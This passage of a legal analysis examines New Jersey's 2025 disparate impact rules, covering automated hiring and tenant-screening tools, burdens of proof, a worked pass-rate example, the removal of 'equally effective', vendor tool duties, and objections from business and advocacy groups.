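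The rules cover only disparate impact, one of the guidance's three routes to liability. Disparate treatment still rests on the statute and the court decisions, and bias audits and most of the other suggested precautions are still voluntary. Only a small part of the rules' text deals with software. Other parts give examples about dress codes, school suspensions, police patrols and solitary confinement.

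In a press release, which InsiderNJ published as *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules*, the state called the rules the most comprehensive of their kind in any state and said they "do not create additional liability". The Division repeated the claim about liability in several replies to critics, though at least one provision, on vendors' tools, is hard to reconcile with it.

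### Automated tools in the rules

The rules keep the 2024 draft's definition of an automated employment decision tool, which covers any system or process that makes employment decisions or helps a person make them. This is at least as broad as the guidance's definition. A "process" need not involve any technology, so a paper scoring sheet might count. The definition matters little, as in the guidance, because the disparate impact test applies to every employment practice.

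The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights illustrates the risk with a computer science company where most employees are white men. Even without data on sex or race, a tool that compares applicants with the current staff may give a woman a lower score because her résumé lists "women's field hockey" instead of "football". It may do the same to a Black applicant who belonged to a Black Student Alliance.

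Another example is an online application that asks whether a person can work Monday through Saturday and screens out anyone who answers no. This may exclude people whose religion forbids work on Saturdays. The rules require a tool that filters applicants by schedule to include a way for them to request a reasonable accommodation.

The Division also adopted, unchanged, the draft provision on inadequately tested tools that the guidance had quoted. Its example is software that infers personality from facial expressions in video interviews. If the developer tested the software mostly on white people without disabilities, it may misread applicants who have darker skin, wear religious headwear, or cannot make certain expressions.

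A rejected applicant would still need evidence of unequal results, since an untested tool might be fair. But an employer with no test results would find it harder to rebut that evidence. The rules do not define adequate testing.

All these examples concern employment. The American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey (ACLU-NJ) and Public Justice, a legal advocacy group, asked for provisions on automated tools in every field. The Division replied that the rules already apply to such tools in all fields, including housing and credit.

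The provision for landlords that comes closest to covering an algorithm concerns credit scores. The press release that InsiderNJ published gives the example of a landlord who automatically refuses everyone with a score below 600. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights had reported in its 2024 proposal that the median score in 2017 was 615 in mainly white areas of Newark and 567 in mainly Black, Hispanic and Latino areas. A cut-off of 600 would therefore accept at least half of the people with scores in the mainly white areas and exclude at least half of those in the mainly Black, Hispanic and Latino areas. A tenant would have a stronger case with figures for the landlord's own applicants than with these neighbourhood figures.

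The Division's preferred alternative is to assess each applicant's ability to pay, including their job and income. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) found a strong preference for individual assessment throughout the rules. The New Jersey Apartment Association, which represents landlords, objected that individual assessments would cause delay and raise rents, and that automatic screening treats everyone neutrally. The Division answered that it does not require individual assessment in every case, and that neutral treatment is not a defence to a claim about unequal effects.

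### Who has to prove what

The guidance described the test for disparate impact. The rules also specify which side must prove each part of the test, and they assign the burden of proof differently for housing.

| Question | Employment, public accommodations and contracting | Housing and housing finance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice disproportionately harm a protected group? | The complainant must show that it does | The complainant must show that it does |
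| Is it necessary for a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest? | The covered entity must show that it is | The covered entity must show that it is |
| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | The complainant must show that there is | The covered entity must show that there is not |

Each side must prove its points by a preponderance of the evidence, which means they are more likely true than not. The evidence must be empirical. A woman could not win by saying that she knows several women a company rejected and several men it hired, but she could use the company's selection rates for men and women. An employer must show that the practice is job related, meaning that it measures fitness for the specific job.

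The rules also cover a practice that has not yet caused harm if it will "predictably" have a disparate impact and the covered entity has approved or announced it. If an employer announced plans to start using a program next month, and tests elsewhere had shown a bias, someone could challenge the decision before the program rejected anyone. They could not challenge internal discussion about whether to buy the program.

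The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights defended the heavier burden on landlords and mortgage lenders by citing a 2004 appellate decision and its own past practice. It also argued that landlords know what other policies they could have adopted, while tenants rarely do, and that the growth of tenant screening reports and online rental platforms has widened this gap. In eviction cases, landlords have lawyers 90% of the time and renters less than 10%.

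ACLU-NJ wanted the same burden in every field, particularly for automated tools. The Division declined because it had no court decisions or agency practice to support the change outside housing. That is a fair legal reason, but the practical argument applies just as well to hiring, because a rejected applicant is unlikely to know which other programs the employer could have bought or how accurate they are.

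Legal Services of New Jersey asked the Division to address credit discrimination in all types of loans. The Division replied that the rules apply to every field the LAD covers. But the sections on burdens of proof mention only employment, public accommodations, contracting, housing and housing finance, so it is unclear who would have to prove what in a dispute over an algorithm that refuses car loans.

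### An example with numbers

Suppose a warehouse company uses a program to choose which applicants to interview. The program passes 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The pass rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978, set the usual federal benchmark of four-fifths, or 0.8. Agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of an adverse impact. The gap of 20 percentage points is also about four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. A rejected woman with these figures would probably succeed on the first question.

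The company then produces data on past employees showing that people with high scores do the job better. If the judge accepts this, the woman bringing the case has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. She points to another program that predicts performance slightly less well but passes 48% of men and 43% of women, a ratio of about 0.9. With the same applicants, it would pass 96 men and 86 women, so the company would have to interview 182 people instead of 160.

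Under the June 2024 draft, an alternative had to be "equally effective", so the company might have ended the case by arguing that the second program was slightly less accurate. The Division deleted those two words, and an alternative now only has to "achieve the same interest". The Division explained in the adoption notice that an alternative may take somewhat more labour, time or money, as long as it actually serves the interest. Twenty-two extra interviews and a slight loss of accuracy would probably not rule out the second program, but a program that barely predicted performance would not qualify. The rules provide no measure for cases in between.

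If the program screened tenants instead, the woman would only have to prove the disparity. The landlord would then have to justify the program and prove that no alternative like the second program existed. The Apartment Association complained that removing the words "equally effective" meant a landlord could win only by showing that no less discriminatory alternative exists, "period". The Division answered that an alternative doesn't count if it fails to serve the landlord's interest, and that landlords are better placed than tenants to compare the options.

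A ratio of 0.9 would not guarantee that the company avoids liability, because New Jersey sets no numerical threshold. The Apartment Association and the New Jersey Civil Justice Institute, a business-backed group, wanted the rules to require a "significantly" disproportionate effect. The Division refused because people might take any fixed standard as a level below which discrimination is allowed, and it left the question to the judge in each case. In the example, the remaining five-point gap is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance, and a claim based on it alone would probably fail.

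The rules incorporate the Uniform Guidelines, but the Division told the state bar association that the Guidelines are non-binding. It promised to apply them in enforcement "to the same extent" as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies do. The Division published this awkward promise in December 2025, the same month that Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate Impact Rules* (2025) noted that the EEOC was no longer pursuing disparate impact theories at all.

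### The argument over "equally effective"

The deletion drew the strongest opposition in the second comment period, which ended in January 2025. The United States and New Jersey Chambers of Commerce and the Civil Justice Institute argued that it departed from federal employment law and weakened the defence of business necessity. They also warned that employers would start taking race into account to avoid disparities. President Trump gave a similar warning in his April 2025 order.

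The Division replied that the phrase appears in neither the federal employment statute nor the 2023 federal housing rule. The US Supreme Court did use it in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Antonio*, but Congress later directed courts to judge alternatives by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision.

The business groups had better support in *Meditz v. City of Newark* (2011), where the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey described an alternative that would serve the employer's goals "as well as the challenged policy". The Division pointed out that the case was about evidence of the initial disparity and did not contain the words "equally effective". That distinction is weak, and the Division's stronger point is that New Jersey courts can depart from federal decisions when they interpret the LAD.

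The Division said the deletion had a minimal effect on the analysis. But Boudjalis (2026), in *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*, written for the consultancy DCI, described a lower bar than under federal law for an alternative's accuracy, cost and efficiency. Boudjalis said employers who have validated a hiring test under federal standards should not assume that it complies with the LAD.

The difference may be smaller for accuracy than for cost. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer choosing between "substantially equally valid" procedures should already use the one with less adverse impact. The second program in the example might qualify. The guidelines would help an applicant less if the proposed alternative were just as accurate but much more expensive.

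### Tools from another company

The guidance had told employers and landlords that buying a tool from a vendor was no defence. Under the December 2025 rules, if a practice has a disparate impact and relies on a vendor's product or system, the covered entity "must take reasonable steps" to ensure that the product is consistent with the LAD.

The 2024 draft followed this sentence with an example in which an employer whose purchased algorithm had a disparate impact would be liable "unless the employer took reasonable steps" beforehand to ensure that it would not have one. ACLU-NJ objected that a court could read this as a defence, letting a company that had made sensible enquiries escape liability even if the algorithm kept rejecting women unfairly. The state bar association asked what steps would be reasonable, and whether a company that took them could still be liable.

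The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights removed the example and explained that it had never intended a defence. A covered entity must therefore take reasonable steps, but it can take them and still lose if the tool discriminates unlawfully. The warehouse company could not win simply by producing a vendor's certificate that its program was fair. The certificate might help show that the company had been careful, but the judge would still ask about the pass rates, the justification and the alternatives.

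This is stricter on employers than the draft, and probably right, because a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether or not the employer made enquiries. But it gives employers less reason to make them. The Division postponed deciding what those enquiries should be, saying it expected to publish more guidance on reasonable steps.

### Other objections to the rules

Most of the other comments arrived by August 2024, five months before the guidance came out, so they respond only to the draft rules. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights reopened comments with its *Notice of Proposed Substantial Changes Upon Adoption* (2024), but it considered new arguments only about those changes.

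The Civil Justice Institute argued that the Division had no authority to write the rules. It said that the LAD does not mention disparate impact and that only courts may set burdens of proof. The Division answered that the LAD does not mention disparate treatment either, and that the Legislature had given it broad power to make rules. It also cited an existing regulation, which courts have quoted with approval, that makes employers prove undue hardship in disability cases. The Division has the stronger argument on the precedents it cites, but the Institute predicted legal challenges, and a court could still reject one part of the rules. The rest would then remain in force because the rules include a severability clause.

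The New Jersey Bankers Association complained about the cost to small businesses and financial institutions. The Division replied that the rules codify existing law, so any cost of compliance comes from duties that businesses already had. This is mostly convincing for the general test, which New Jersey courts had used for years. It is less convincing for vendors' tools, because the Division itself calls the reasonable steps an "affirmative requirement" and cited no earlier New Jersey decision that imposed one.

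The New Jersey Business & Industry Association (NJBIA) objected to the hiring examples. It said that automated tools are common and efficient, and that it was inconsistent to warn employers about both these tools and word-of-mouth recruitment. The Division replied that it had banned neither method, and that both are subject to the same test.

Insurers got more of what they wanted. Seven insurance companies and trade groups argued that the LAD does not cover insurance, which the state's Department of Banking and Insurance already regulates. The Division deleted three definitions that mentioned insurance or underwriting: "housing financial assistance", "lending institutions" and "real estate-related transaction". It said this neither extended nor limited the LAD. The deletions leave open whether someone could use the LAD to challenge an algorithm that sets home insurance prices. They also leave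 "housing financial assistance" undefined, although the rules still use the term in assigning the burden of proof.

ACLU-NJ noted that someone who does not know a program rejected her cannot bring a claim or ask for an accommodation. It suggested that the Division look for ways to make covered entities disclose their use of automated tools. The Division replied that notice requirements did not belong in rules on disparate impact and pointed to its educational work, including the January guidance.

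The Division also declined a request to make schools, shops and other public accommodations keep relevant records for two years, noting that the rules impose no such duty on anyone else. A complainant therefore needs statistics that the rules do not require the covered entity to keep or reveal. She could try to obtain them during a lawsuit, or the Division could subpoena them, but someone would first have to suspect the tool. The Division also clarified that organisations can file disparate impact complaints where its procedures or the LAD allow it. This may help a little, because an advocacy group that hears from many rejected applicants is more likely to notice a pattern than any one of them.

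### The first year under the rules

Lawyers for employers expected the Division to use the rules against hiring software. The law firm Morgan Lewis considered the rules' attention to AI their most important practical feature and predicted that automated tools would draw enforcement scrutiny.

In March 2026 the Division published answers to frequently asked questions about the rules. According to Boudjalis, the answers list inadequately tested automated tools as a possible source of unlawful disparate impact, alongside older practices such as English-only policies and driver's licence requirements. Boudjalis counted New Jersey among four states that had codified protections against disparate impact, and advised employers to list every selection tool they use, monitor its results by group and validate any tool that produces a disparity. The article treats validation under the Uniform Guidelines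 as a requirement, but the Division had described the guidelines as non-binding. An employer would still need that kind of evidence to justify its tool if an applicant proved a disparity.

By February 2026 New Jersey had a new governor, Mikie Sherrill, and a new attorney general, Jennifer Davenport. On 28 April Davenport announced a renewed focus on housing discrimination, which she linked to the federal government's retreat from civil rights enforcement (Blackburn, 2026, *Davenport says AG's office, Civil Rights Division will refocus on enforcing housing*). The Division was finalising penalties against 14 housing providers under the Fair Chance in Housing Act, the state's separate law on tenants' criminal records. It had also issued findings of 11 violations of the LAD's ban on source-of-income discrimination, which protects tenants with housing vouchers. A landlord could easily build either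 kind of exclusion into screening software.
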